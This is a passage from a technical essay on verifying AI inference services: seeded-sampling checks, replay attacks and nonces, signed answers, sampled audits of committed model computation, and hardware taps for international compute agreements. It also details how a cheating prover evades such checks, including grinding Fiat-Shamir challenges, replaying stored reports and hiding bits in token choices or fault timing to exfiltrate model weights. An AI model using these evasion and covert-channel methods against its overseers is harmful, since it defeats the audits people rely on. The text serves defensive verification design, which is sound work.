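An exact check would also reject many honest services. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order varies with the hardware and how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different outputs.

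Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for small differences. At each position, the verifier finds the token that scores highest in its own calculation and measures how far below it the service's token scores. The gap is zero if the two tokens match, and usually small if rounding reversed the order of two tokens with close scores. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with what honest services produce.

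The method was tested on three open models with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens of output per prompt. With the right seed, between 95% and nearly 100% of the verifier's tokens matched the service's, depending on the model, hardware and software. With the wrong seed, 76% to 85% still matched, because one candidate token is often so much more likely than the others that the noise doesn't change the choice. The evidence of which seed was used therefore comes from the remaining tokens.

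Karvonen and colleagues measured how well the method separates wrong-seed output from honest output when the verifier may wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models, the method scored 0.67 with 10 tokens, 0.87 with 30, 0.998 with 100 and 1.000 with 300, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The internal fingerprints scored only about 0.51 because they test whether the model processed the text, not how the service selected each token.

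These results may be too optimistic for a client that faces a deliberate cheat. The wrong-seed text came from a model that was sampling normally, whereas a cheat would store text with as many favourites as possible. Allowing for rounding also makes this easier. Consider a simple rule that accepts a 200-token report if no more than 10 tokens disagree, and assume that the tokens are independent:

| Report | Tokens that agree on average | Chance of passing |
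|---|---|---|
| Honest and new | 98% | about 399 in 400 |
| Old, sampled normally | 85% | about 1 in 140,000 |
| Old, chosen for likely words | 90% | about 1 in 120 |

Odds of one in 120 are far weaker than the exact check's 1.4 billion to one, but the client can recover much of the loss by asking for a longer report. With 1,000 tokens and the same 5% allowance, a text of likely words passes less than once in 100 million attempts. Karvonen and colleagues' gap score also uses more of the evidence than a count of mismatches.

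The seed can help expose spliced text if the client checks each passage separately. On these assumptions, an old passage of 100 tokens would have about 15 mismatches, and a new one about two. But in a 2,000-token report, the old passage would raise the expected total only from 40 to 53, an increase that ordinary variation could easily hide.

An honest service can also produce a mismatch if its prompt format or settings differ from what the client expects. When Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services running the same model, two of them used an older prompt format, which probably accounted for much of their divergence. The client and the service need to agree on the exact prompt and settings before a mismatch can count as evidence of old text.

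#### What the service can still prepare

The client must control the whole prompt. If the service can add its own notes, it can insert last week's report with an instruction to copy it word for word. Each token of the copy is almost certain, so the copy passes with nearly any seed. The model did generate the copy after t₀, but the content is a week old.

Even with a fixed prompt, the service can do some work before *r* arrives. The seed affects only the choice between tokens, so the service can process the prompt and calculate the scores for the first token. It can then calculate the scores that would follow each possible first token, each possible second token, and so on. If every token is an even choice between two words, about a million calculations cover all the possible openings of 20 tokens. When *r* arrives, the service looks up the right opening and starts generating at token 21.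 Each further token doubles the number of calculations, so the service cannot prepare much more than this. Putting *r* at the start of the prompt as well prevents this preparation, because every score then depends on *r*.

Seeded checks need a copy of the model's weights, knowledge of the sampling program and a service that lets the client set the seed. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, already accepts a seed with each request. Karvonen and colleagues had not tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a smaller model proposes tokens for the main one to accept or reject. If a service keeps its weights private, a client can't run the check and has to put *r* into the task or rely on an auditor with access to the model.

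## Old answers presented as new

The client should reject an answer whose nonce belongs to another day, another client or an abandoned version of the conversation, even if every paragraph of the answer depends on that nonce.

*A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (Syverson, 1994) defines a replay as capturing a message, or a piece of one, for later use. It sorts replays by the message's origin and destination. The message can come from an old exchange, another exchange that is still running, or the same exchange. It can go back to its sender, to a third party, or to the intended recipient after a delay. Any origin can combine with any destination, which gives nine types.

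### What the attacker reuses

In the simplest case, an attacker resends an old answer to the same recipient. In Syverson's example, Ann signs a request to move money between two accounts. An eavesdropper, Eve, can repeat the transfer by sending a copy of the request, even though she can't sign anything herself. An AI agent that signs only the word "approved" for one invoice has the same problem, because anyone with a copy can use it to approve the next invoice.

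The attacker can also reuse an answer made for another verifier. Suppose two clients monitor the same twelve suppliers and both take the 09:00:00 value from drand's quicknet as their challenge. The service can write one report and sell it to both. The report is fresh for each of them, but the second client has paid for work that the service did for the first. Each client can avoid this by hashing the beacon's value with its own name and a session number, which gives every request a different *r*.

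In a reflection, the verifier answers its own challenge, as A did in Clark's example. An ordinary client is safe from this because it never answers challenges, but agents that test each other, as in one version of Xu and colleagues' scheme, are vulnerable. An impostor that receives a hard question from agent A can open a second session with A, ask the same question and return A's answer. If every signed answer names the agent that produced it, A can reject any that carries its own name.

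In a long conversation, the service can answer from an earlier state of the conversation. For example, if the client corrects a supplier's debt from €40,000 to €14,000 in the fourth turn, but the service answers the sixth turn from its records of the first three, the answer may use the wrong debt even though every part of it depends on a new nonce.

No single precaution covers all these cases. Syverson points out that a freshness check alone helps only against messages from old exchanges, because when two exchanges run at once, every message is new. Naming the sender stops reflections but not replays to a third party or late delivery to the intended recipient.

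He describes an attack in which every value is recent, against a protocol that uses a server to give Ann and Bob a shared key. The last message to Bob should contain Ann's name, the new key and Bob's nonce, encrypted under a key that only Bob and the server hold. Eve has seen both parties' nonces sent unencrypted. She opens a second exchange with Bob, posing as Ann, and submits the two nonces joined together as a single nonce. Bob encrypts Ann's name and the joined nonces under that same key and sends the result to the server. Eve intercepts it and returns it to Bob as the last message of the first exchange. Bob finds Ann's name and his own nonce where he expects them, and he accepts the value between them as the new key. That value is Ann's nonce, which Eve knows. A format that labels each field and states its length would have prevented the confusion.

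### The verifier's steps

A verifier that wants to reject all these replays can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random nonce of at least 128 bits.
2. Store it with the session number, the name of the intended service, a hash of the request and an expiry time. In a conversation, also store the turn number and a hash of the history so far.
3. Send the nonce and the session details with the request.
4. When an answer arrives, look up its nonce, and reject the answer unless the store has an unused, unexpired entry for it.
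5. Check the signature with the key of the service named in that entry. Check that it covers the nonce, both parties' names, the output and the other stored details, each in a labelled field.
6. Mark the nonce as used, and accept the answer only if the nonce was still unused at that moment.

In the last step, the program has to look up the nonce and mark it as used in a single operation, or two copies that arrive together can both pass. Attesto, a software library that performs a similar check for web servers, does this with one instruction that adds an identifier only if the table doesn't already contain it. The program checks the signature before marking the nonce because otherwise anyone who saw the nonce could send junk with it and use it up before the real answer arrived.

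These steps match an answer to a request, but the client still has to check that the text itself depends on *r*.

### A store or a time window

A simpler check accepts any validly signed message with a recent time on it. Many web servers must decide whether to rely on this check for requests from client software. Under *RFC 9449* (2023), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the client signs each request with a private key to prove that it holds that key. Each proof contains the time and an identifier that the client chose. The server can't know which identifier to expect, so it can only check the time and remember past identifiers to detect repeats.

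According to Attesto's documentation, if the server keeps no such record, an attacker who captures a proof can reuse it for the whole acceptance window, which is 60 seconds by default. A participant in *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion of the standard among developers, notes that a nonce alone doesn't solve this. A server may accept the same nonce in many proofs until the nonce expires. A nonce used that way only limits the age of a proof, much as a timestamp does.

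The record of nonces takes little memory. At 1,000 requests a second, a server with a five-minute window has to store 300,000 nonces, which take up 4.8 MB at 16 bytes each. If each entry also holds the session, recipient and expiry time, for a total of perhaps 100 bytes, the record takes 30 MB. A 24-hour window would require about 1.4 GB for the nonces alone.

Whether a client needs the record depends on what it does with the answers. If it only wants text less than five minutes old, a second copy within that time does no harm. If it asks the same question twenty times to see how much the answers vary, copies will make the service look more consistent than it is. If it pays an invoice on each approval, one extra copy may cost it the full amount.

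Recording past messages works well with a time window, because the window limits how long the server must remember them. GnuTLS's *Anti-replay protection* describes this combination for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A returning client can send data with its first message, before the server has authenticated it. GnuTLS records these first messages and rejects the early data in any duplicate. The record would otherwise grow forever, so the server can restrict it to a time window. The IETF's current TLS 1.3 standard also lists single-use tickets, which a server can delete after accepting them.

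Single use is harder to enforce across several machines. After one machine accepts an answer, a copy may reach another before that machine has a record that the nonce was used. *RFC 9449* warns of this problem for one-time login codes on replicated servers. Attesto's in-memory store starts only if the operator states that it runs on a single machine. A verifier that issues its own nonces can prevent the problem by sending each answer back to the machine that issued its nonce.

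A crash is also less dangerous when the verifier issues the nonces. If it loses its stored list of unanswered nonces, it will reject the answers that arrive later, which is inconvenient but safe, whereas a server that loses its list of used identifiers will accept every replay still inside the window.

### Signed answers from a language-model service

A client of an AI service needs only a small store, with one entry for each unanswered request. But the service usually returns unsigned text, so the client has no signature to check in step 5. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes adding a signature to existing APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a service.

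To turn the extension on, the client adds a field to its request, and it can put a nonce in that field. The service, or a gateway the client trusts, hashes the nonce together with the parts of the request the client chose to protect. It also hashes the output, then signs both hashes and returns them with the nonce. The client recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the request and the text it received, and compares them with the signed ones. If a reseller sends an old signed answer, the comparison fails because the old request hash was computed from a different nonce.

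Without a nonce, identical requests produce identical hashes. A client that sends the same prompt every morning could receive last week's report with last week's signature, and it would still pass verification. The signed object may include issue and expiry times, but these give the client only a time window. Guan leaves the nonce optional so that existing software keeps working, but recommends that services strongly encourage random nonces wherever freshness or privacy matters.

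A request hash can reveal a short prompt to an observer who tests guesses against it. If a log exposes the hash of a prompt such as "Is supplier seven insolvent?", the observer can write out a million likely questions, hash each in the required format and look for a match, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. A random nonce prevents this if the observer sees only the hash. But in Guan's sample response the nonce appears next to the hash, and an observer who has both can include the nonce in every guess. The nonce then only stops the observer from using a ready-made table or matching identical prompts across responses. A client that wants to hide short prompts has to keep the nonce out of its logs as well.

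AEX also leaves the prompt unchanged. The nonce travels in the extra field, so it reaches the model only if the client copies it into the prompt. This stops a reseller that lacks the signing key from passing off an old answer as new. It doesn't stop the service itself from signing a stored report, and Guan accepts that a dishonest signer defeats the scheme. Verification takes about half a millisecond for a simple reply, though Guan measured this on a single computer with a program standing in for the language model.

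### Proofs and conversations

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) deals with a service that may itself cheat. The service publishes a *commitment* to its model, a short value that fixes the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. After each response, it produces a proof that it holds a record of a computation leading from the request to the response under the committed model, within stated error limits. The client can check the proof without a copy of the weights.

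In each exchange, the client chooses a nonce of at least 128 bits, which prevents the service from sending an old response with its old proof. The service also generates a new 256-bit nonce for every attempt, but this can't protect the client from replay, because the service could reuse an old nonce along with the old response and proof.

The server's nonce instead protects the model by helping to determine the random numbers used to pick each word. Without it, a client could send its own nonce repeatedly with slightly different prompts, get the same random numbers every time, and learn about the model's hidden scores by seeing when the chosen word changed. Song uses a random value rather than a counter because a client could use a counter to work out how many requests other customers had made.

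The client's nonce may not stop the service from making a new proof for old text. The service can run the model over a stored report, as it could with Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprints, and record that computation under new nonces. Some tokens in the report will differ from those the new random numbers would have produced. By default, however, Song's check guarantees detection only if at least half the tokens break the sampling rule. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, only 15% to 24% of tokens differed when the seed was wrong. If Song's sampler behaves similarly, the stored report would pass.

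Presenting an old answer as new would save a service little computing, since Song argues that producing a valid record takes at least as much computing as honest generation. But a client that cares about the date should ask for a stricter limit. Lowering Song's limits from 50% to 10% would catch text with 15% of its tokens wrong. It would also raise the number of samples in each proof from 315 to 2,073, which multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Proofs are already slow, and one for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took about 450 seconds on a GPU.

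Song links the turns of a conversation with *anchors*. Each turn's anchor is a hash of the session number, the turn number, the previous anchor, the request, the response, the model's hidden reasoning and a random value that prevents anyone from guessing the contents. The proof for the next turn must show that the model worked from the history hashed into the previous anchor.

In the conversation about the €14,000 debt, this chain prevents the service from claiming that an answer follows the fifth turn when it follows the third. The service can still present the answer as a new fourth turn, and the proof will be valid because the first three turns led to the state used to generate the answer. The client can detect this only if it has kept the anchor from the fifth turn and sees that the new answer doesn't continue from it. A client that has lost its latest anchor may accept the older history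 as complete.

A client with two devices needs to compare the chains on both, because the service could continue from the third turn on a laptop and from the fifth on a phone, and each chain would look unbroken on its own.

### Stored completions without an attacker

An honest service can also return old answers, because services store results to save money. A response cache returns a whole stored completion without running the model, whereas with prompt caching the model still writes each answer afresh. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes caches that reuse internal states computed for a similar but different prompt. The model then writes a new answer based partly on those states.

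Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, looked for response caching while collecting data to identify models by their answers to trivial questions, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". He put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and usually repeated each one 30 times at temperature 1. His measurements would have been worthless if a provider had stored the first answer and returned it every time.

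Of the 326,047 responses, 13.4% showed a prompt cache hit, which didn't affect the results. To find stored completions, Bruckner looked for answers that were identical at a temperature where they would normally vary and that also arrived unusually fast, with little variation in the delay.

Identical answers to questions like these are weak evidence of caching on their own. Qwen3-Max, for example, chose 42 all 30 times when Bruckner asked in English for a number between 1 and 100. Across the study, 2,040 combinations of model, task and language, almost a third of the total, gave the same answer every time. Only 14 of these had a median delay less than half the model's usual delay. All 14 had ordinary delays of under a second, which Bruckner attributes to changes in server load. None was nearly instant, and he concluded there was no sign of response caching.

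That is reasonable evidence against a simple cache that returns one stored answer at full speed. The screen could miss several other arrangements:

- A provider could store a few dozen answers to each question and return one at random, so the answers would still vary.
- It could wait for a second before it returned a stored answer.
- It could use the cache for a minority of requests, which would leave the median delay almost unchanged.
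- If it cached every question for a model, that model's usual delay would fall too, and no single question would look fast by comparison.

One-word answers also make the test harder, because a model produces them so quickly that network delay can hide the time saved by reusing a stored one. A client testing a service directly should ask twice for a few hundred words of free prose at temperature 1. Given the entropy that Karvonen and colleagues measured, two independent answers of that length would almost never match word for word, so an exact repeat would be strong evidence of a stored completion. Two different answers would be weaker evidence of live generation, because the provider might have stored both.

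### What a nonce does to a cache

The simplest response cache looks up a hash of the full prompt and returns a stored answer only if it finds an exact match. A new nonce in the prompt prevents a match, because changing one character changes the hash. If the client instead sends the nonce in a separate field, as in AEX, a cache that hashes only the prompt will still match a repeated prompt and return the old answer.

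Many services use a looser method called semantic caching, which Zhang and colleagues say AWS and Microsoft have adopted. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new prompt's numbers are close enough to those of a stored prompt, the cache returns the stored answer. This lets users who word the same question differently share an answer, even if they are customers of different companies.

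Such a cache is designed to ignore small changes, and a nonce may be one of them. In a prompt with 10,000 tokens of accounts, a random string of 30 tokens adds almost nothing to the overall meaning. If the embedding model reads only the start of a long prompt, as many do, a nonce at the end does not affect the embedding. The service may then return yesterday's report even though no one intended to deceive the client.

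Zhang and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often such a cache is wrong. If a stored answer would be correct for a fraction *c* of incoming requests and the cache returns it for a fraction *h*, at least 1 − *c*/*h* of those returns are wrong. For example, if an answer is correct for 20% of requests but the cache returns it for 30%, at least a third of those returns are wrong. When *r* sets the order of the twelve suppliers, a stored report is right for about one request in 479 million, so nearly every return is wrong and will fail the client's check on the order.

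A client that pastes a nonce into the prompt but never checks the answer for it gets no such warning. If a client does check and the check fails, it should ask the service to turn off response caching, then send a new nonce before concluding that the service is cheating.

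## Fixing the work before the challenge is drawn

In the methods so far, the client releases *r* first and the service writes the report afterwards. An auditor checking whether the service ran the right model often reverses this order. The service finishes the report, keeps a record of the computation behind it, and sends the client a commitment to both. The client draws a random challenge only after receiving the commitment, and the challenge selects which parts of the record the service must open for checking.

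Suppose the service keeps a file of workings for each of the twelve suppliers. If the client announces in advance that it will check suppliers three and seven, the service can do those two properly and invent the other ten. If the service must instead send a hash of every file before the client picks two at random, it doesn't know which files to get right, and it can't change a file afterwards because the hash would no longer match. If it invented one file, the client has a one in six chance of finding it. If it invented ten, it avoids detection only if the client picks the two genuine files, a one in 66 chance.

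### What the challenge shows about time

The challenge in this exchange is not evidence that the report is recent. The service completed the report and the record before *r* existed, so nothing in either depends on *r*. It could take last year's report and record, commit to both this morning, and open whichever files the client selects. The files would all pass because the record is genuine. The client learns only that the service could not tailor the record to the check.

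The commitment, like a published hash, gives only the latest possible date for the record. A client that also wants the earliest possible date can send one random string with the request and a second after the commitment arrives. If the text of the report depends on the first string, the service must have finished the report after the client sent that string and before it sent the second.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts a nonce inside the commitment. The provider records a trace of how a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into separate features, describes each token of the answer. It hashes the trace in a Merkle tree, the pairwise scheme that Bayer and colleagues used for newspaper notices, together with the nonce and hashes of the prompt and answer. It publishes the tree's top value, called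 the root, and the verifier then asks to see the trace at random positions. The provider can't switch to a different trace at that point, because it wouldn't match the root. If the client chose the nonce, the root must be newer than the nonce, but the answer may be older, just as a new signature can cover an old report.

### Choosing what to check

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) has the prover commit to the value of every neuron in the model's computation. The verifier can check one neuron by recomputing its value from the model's weights and the neurons that feed into it. The researchers first considered checking neurons at random, but a substituted model usually produced visible discrepancies only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably pass.

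The protocol by Anchuri and colleagues instead checks a random path through the network. The verifier picks a random output neuron, checks it, moves to one of its inputs at random, and continues back to the prompt, whose values the prover can't change. In tests on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a language model, proving took milliseconds, whereas full cryptographic proofs take minutes. The researchers conjecture that it is hard for a cheating prover to construct a false record in which most paths look consistent. The natural attacks they tried all failed, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

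An early commitment doesn't help if the prover can predict which parts the verifier will check. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers a verifier that always examines the layers with the greatest effect on the output. A prover that knows this rule can tamper with the layers the verifier never examines. The remedy is to draw the layers at random after the prover publishes its commitment, and to guarantee a minimum chance of examining any layer the prover tampers with.

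An auditor can also sample whole requests. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends queries that look like any customer's and identifies itself only after the response arrives. It then asks for a proof that the committed model produced the response. The provider has to log the model's scores for every request, because it can't tell which ones the auditor sent. The log takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models.

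### Sealing a language model's computation

*Seal, Then Sample*, published in September 2026, measures the cost of this order on three language models. It divides a model's computation into consecutive chunks. A model with *L* transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model, has 2*L* + 3 chunks, so Llama-2-70B, with 80 blocks, has 163. An audit has four steps:

1. The service runs the model and commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. The paper calls this sealing.
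2. A challenge selects some of the chunks at random.
3. The service produces a cryptographic proof that each selected chunk turns its committed input into its committed output. It always proves the chunks at the two ends as well.
4. The client works out for itself which chunks the challenge selected, and checks that the service proved exactly those.

Neighbouring chunks share one committed boundary, so the service can't give one value as the output of a chunk and another as the input of the next. The two end chunks connect the computation to the client's prompt and to the answer the client received. Without them, the service could offer valid proofs from the middle of some other request. The end chunks don't prove that the chunks between them are correct, because an attacker can invent the values at an interior boundary and compute the rest honestly from there.

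Let *M* be the number of chunks open to random selection, *b* the number of invalid ones among them, and *s* the number the challenge selects. There are C(*M*, *s*) possible samples, where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *M*. Of these, C(*M* − *b*, *s*) contain no invalid chunk. The service therefore escapes with probability

*q* = C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*).

With one invalid chunk, the probability of missing it simplifies to 1 − *s*/*M*. In the Llama-2-70B run, *M* was 161 and *s* was 3, so the sample would have included a single invalid chunk with probability 3/161, or 1.86%. Sampling twenty chunks would raise this to 12.4%. If eight chunks were invalid, a sample of twenty would include at least one of them about 66% of the time.

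The figure is low because the proofs take a lot of computation. The service needed about 13.5 hours to run the model and 21 minutes to seal the 163 chunks and prove five of them. The client needed 46 seconds to check the result, without a copy of the weights. This was one run on a machine with 2 TB of memory, for a text of at most eight tokens. On TinyLlama, a much smaller model, proving five random chunks and the two ends took 277 seconds, against 1,256 seconds for all 47 chunks. This sampling saves the service 78% of the proving time but gives the client only an 11% chance of finding a single invalid chunk.

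Repeated audits are more likely to catch a service that corrupts one chunk every time. If each audit draws a new sample, the chance of catching the service at least once is 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160. *Seal, Then Sample* can pack twelve requests into one proof, which took 182 seconds in a test where separate proofs would have taken about 1,188. But all twelve requests share one sample, so they count as one audit and give the client only one chance to catch the service.

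The proofs apply to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. For TinyLlama, that version and the ordinary one chose the same next token at about 85% of positions in a test text. A service could answer customers with the ordinary model and run the whole-number version later for the auditor. The proof would then cover the later run but would not show that the earlier one took place.

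### A challenge the prover computes for itself

Waiting for the client to send a challenge is inconvenient, especially if many people will check the same proof. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed that the prover can avoid the wait by hashing its commitment and using the result as the challenge. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, and the prover can't pick the sample directly because it can't control what the hash function returns.

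The prover can, however, change the commitment. Each change gives a new hash and therefore a new sample, so a cheating prover can keep trying until the sample misses the forged parts. This is called grinding, and it happens on the prover's own computer before the client sees anything.

Grinding isn't a practical threat to most cryptographic proofs, because a false proof might pass with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt, and no computer could make enough attempts. In a sampled audit, however, a forgery may go undetected one time in thirty, or nearly every time, so a prover needs far fewer attempts. *NanoZK* (2026), another scheme that proves selected layers, correctly warns that a prover that knows the selection in advance can tamper with everything else. But it recommends the Fiat–Shamir method for making the selection, which lets the prover search for one that misses the tampering.

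*Seal, Then Sample* measures the attack on GPT-2, which has 27 chunks, of which 25 are open to random selection. The attacker forges the values at one interior boundary, which makes the chunks on both sides of it invalid. It commits to the forged values, computes the sample, and tries another commitment if the sample includes either chunk. An attempt takes about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, since the attacker redoes only the commitment and doesn't rerun the model. On average it should need 1/*q* attempts, and over 200 trials at each setting it needed very nearly that:

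| Random chunks checked | Chance that one draw catches the forgery | Expected attempts | Average attempts in the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 2.86 | 3.00 |

Even the unluckiest trial with ten chunks took only 16 attempts, or about a fifth of a second.

The experiment checked at most ten chunks, but its timing is enough to calculate what happens with twenty. The attacker escapes if both invalid chunks are among the five that the sample leaves out, so *q* = (5/25) × (4/24) = 1/30. A client that draws the challenge itself would catch this forgery 97% of the time. Under Fiat–Shamir, the attacker needs about 30 attempts on average, which take about 0.4 seconds. Checking 23 of the 25 chunks would raise the average to 300 attempts, still under four seconds. Checking 24 or more would always catch the forgery,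 because the sample would include at least one of the invalid chunks.

Grinding therefore weakens audits that look strong the most. With three samples on Llama-2-70B, an attacker with two invalid chunks would need only 1.04 attempts on average, so it would usually pass without grinding. Grinding also removes the benefit of repeating the audit, because an attacker that searches each time for a sample that misses the invalid chunks will pass the 160th audit as easily as the first.

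### One commitment and one draw

The fix is to take the challenge from a source outside the prover after the commitment is final. A forgery then has only one chance to escape detection. *Seal, Then Sample* tested this by fixing one forged GPT-2 commitment and drawing samples from 2,000 different challenge strings. With ten chunks checked, the forgery escaped detection 33.9% of the time, close to the calculated 35%.

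For this to work, the auditor first gives each request a session number tied to the model, the prompt, the claimed answer and the sampling rule. A trusted registration service then records exactly one commitment for that session. The auditor must wait for that record before issuing the challenge, which is either a nonce or the value of a beacon round that both sides agreed on in advance. The commitment, the challenge and the sampling rule together determine the sample. A date on the beacon value is not enough, because it doesn't show when the commitment became final.

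If the registration service accepted several commitments for the same request, the prover could register many forgeries, wait for the challenge and present one that escaped detection, even if the beacon were honest. If the challenge checked twenty GPT-2 chunks, registering 30 forgeries would give the prover a 64% chance that at least one escapes, and registering 100 would give it a 97% chance.

Retries create the same weakness, but it is harder to notice. A service that would fail on its sample can report a crash and ask to start again. If it gets a new draw, its chance of escape roughly doubles, from 3.3% to 6.6% over two attempts, and with unlimited retries it will eventually pass. The auditor should therefore attach a retry to the original request and keep both the commitment and the challenge unchanged. An honest service that crashed loses only the time it takes to redo the proof, provided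 it kept its record of the computation.

The service may also refuse to open the selected chunks. If refusals carry no penalty, a cheating service will refuse whenever the sample includes a forged chunk, and the audit will never catch it. But treating every refusal as cheating would punish honest services for power cuts. A reasonable compromise is to set a deadline, count missed deadlines against the service, and check which samples they follow, since genuine faults should have little to do with which chunks the challenge picked.

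A service that cares only about money will cheat unless the expected penalty exceeds the gain. With a detection chance of 3/161, the penalty must be at least 54 times the gain if the auditor checks every request, and 537 times if it checks one in ten.

The *Seal, Then Sample* software separates sealing from proving, accepts an outside challenge, and lets the client check that the service used the right one. Whoever deploys it has to provide the rest, including the registration service, a way to enforce one commitment per request, a connection to a real beacon, and deadlines and penalties. All the proving times in the paper come from runs that had no outside challenge and used cryptographic parameters the software generated locally for testing. Anyone who kept the secret behind such parameters might be able to forge proofs. TrueOpen, the company that produced the work, intends to use the protocol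 in its own network and so has a commercial interest in its adoption.

### Committing to a data centre's traffic

Several 2026 proposals apply the same order to entire data centres. They concern agreements between countries that limit how each may use AI. The prover operates the data centre, and the verifier may be a rival government that must not see the model's weights or customers' data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that copy passing data, on every link between the computers and the outside world. The taps hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The prover delivers it to an isolated facility, where other computers repeat the declared computation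 and check that it produces the recorded output. The prover can't grind because the verifier draws the sample itself, after the traffic has passed the taps.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks and 0.1% of the records false, the probability is 96%, however much traffic the data centre handles. The method is suited to catching large-scale cheating, because if only one record in a billion were false, the same 3,200 checks would find a false record with a probability of about three in a million.

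Both parties record when each hash arrives, which shows when an answer left the data centre but not when a model wrote it. The prover could send a stored answer to a routine question, and recomputation would still confirm that the declared model gives that answer. To rule this out, the verifier needs an answer that depends on a nonce in the request. The taps also hash incoming traffic, so they would record hashes of both the request and the answer.

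Cankaya and colleagues also use commitments to stop a prover from hiding messages in network packet fields that ought to be random. A device at the tap overwrites these fields with values that neither side controls. As with the paired beacons, the prover and the verifier each commit to a random value before either reveals one. The device combines the two values and prepares the results in bulk so that packets don't have to wait.

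Refusals are a problem at this scale too. The prover can cut off an answer, blame a hardware fault, and signal up to 13 bits by choosing where to stop. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs has about 96 real faults a day, so a prover that stays within the normal rate could leak roughly a thousand bits a day. That is far too little to leak a model, but it could convey a short result.

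The model's words could carry much more hidden data. Using results from Rinberg and colleagues, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the allowance for rounding leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. If the same data centre ran at full capacity and the prover controlled every answer, the prover could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. So for this purpose, the value of a random sample of records is limited by the quality of the recomputation that follows.

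*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring that leftover freedom. A device controlled by the verifier records commitments to encrypted traffic, and the verifier periodically selects an output at random. The prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts the output well. Better predictions leave less room for hidden data in the output. To keep the data confidential, the prover could do the recomputation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could do it inside one that the prover controls. Alternatively, the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

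#### What a failed check means

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out what should happen when a check fails. If the prover can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed. If the data matches but recomputation gives a different output, both sides have to investigate, because the prover may have lied about the computation or the equipment may have malfunctioned. The computers in the checking facility belong to different parties, and if their results differ, the facility releases no result and an investigation begins.

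The draft doesn't settle how such an investigation would end. Cankaya notes that a prover could cheat with little risk if it could blame every mismatch on a fault, but that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. He suggests testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are normal.

Because the commitments don't expire, the verifier can recheck old records with better software. A prover that disguises a forbidden computation today therefore has to guess what checks will exist in several years. Later checks require the prover to keep the data, or be able to reproduce it exactly, for as long as the agreement allows challenges.

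Choosing the sample is also difficult in practice, because the taps are deliberately simple and cut the traffic into pieces without detecting where a file or an answer begins. A randomly chosen hash might cover half of one answer and the start of another. The verifier can ask for long stretches that are bound to contain whole answers, or the prover can supply an index of which hashes belong to which files. The verifier doesn't have to trust the index, because the checking facility compares it with the data.

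#### What exists so far

Nobody has yet built a complete version of one of these systems. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation of their tap handles about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They think engineering can close the gap, because other researchers have used a programmable network switch to rewrite packet fields at 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers only a plan for a prototype, and Cankaya presents his overview as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes.

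The approach also assumes that data can leave only through the taps. The prover owns the building and might send signals by radio or through the power lines, so the verifier needs to guard and inspect the site. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them.

Recomputation is more developed. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya examined two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library. Both gave results that an auditor can reproduce exactly, without slower settings, if the operator records enough about each run and avoids operations whose order varies by chance. The record must include the hardware type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among processors, and the batch size (the number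 of requests the model processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as a single number.

If this holds across a real data centre, the verifier would no longer have to tolerate rounding differences, and most of the 40 million bits a second would disappear. So far Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on different hardware with an emulator for a small model, Qwen3 4B. He has not optimised the emulator for speed. The delay a verifier can accept depends mainly on how many records it wants to sample.

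## Deadlines and the time an answer takes

The client's string sets the earliest time the service could have started any work that depends on *r*. A deadline limits how much work the service can do, or how much outside help it can get, between that time and its answer. This can rule out slow ways of producing a new report, such as paying someone to write it by hand.

To separate honest services from a particular kind of cheating, the deadline has to fall between their times. If *h* is the longest an honest service takes, *d* the longest network delay and *f* the fastest anyone could cheat in that way, the deadline Δ must satisfy

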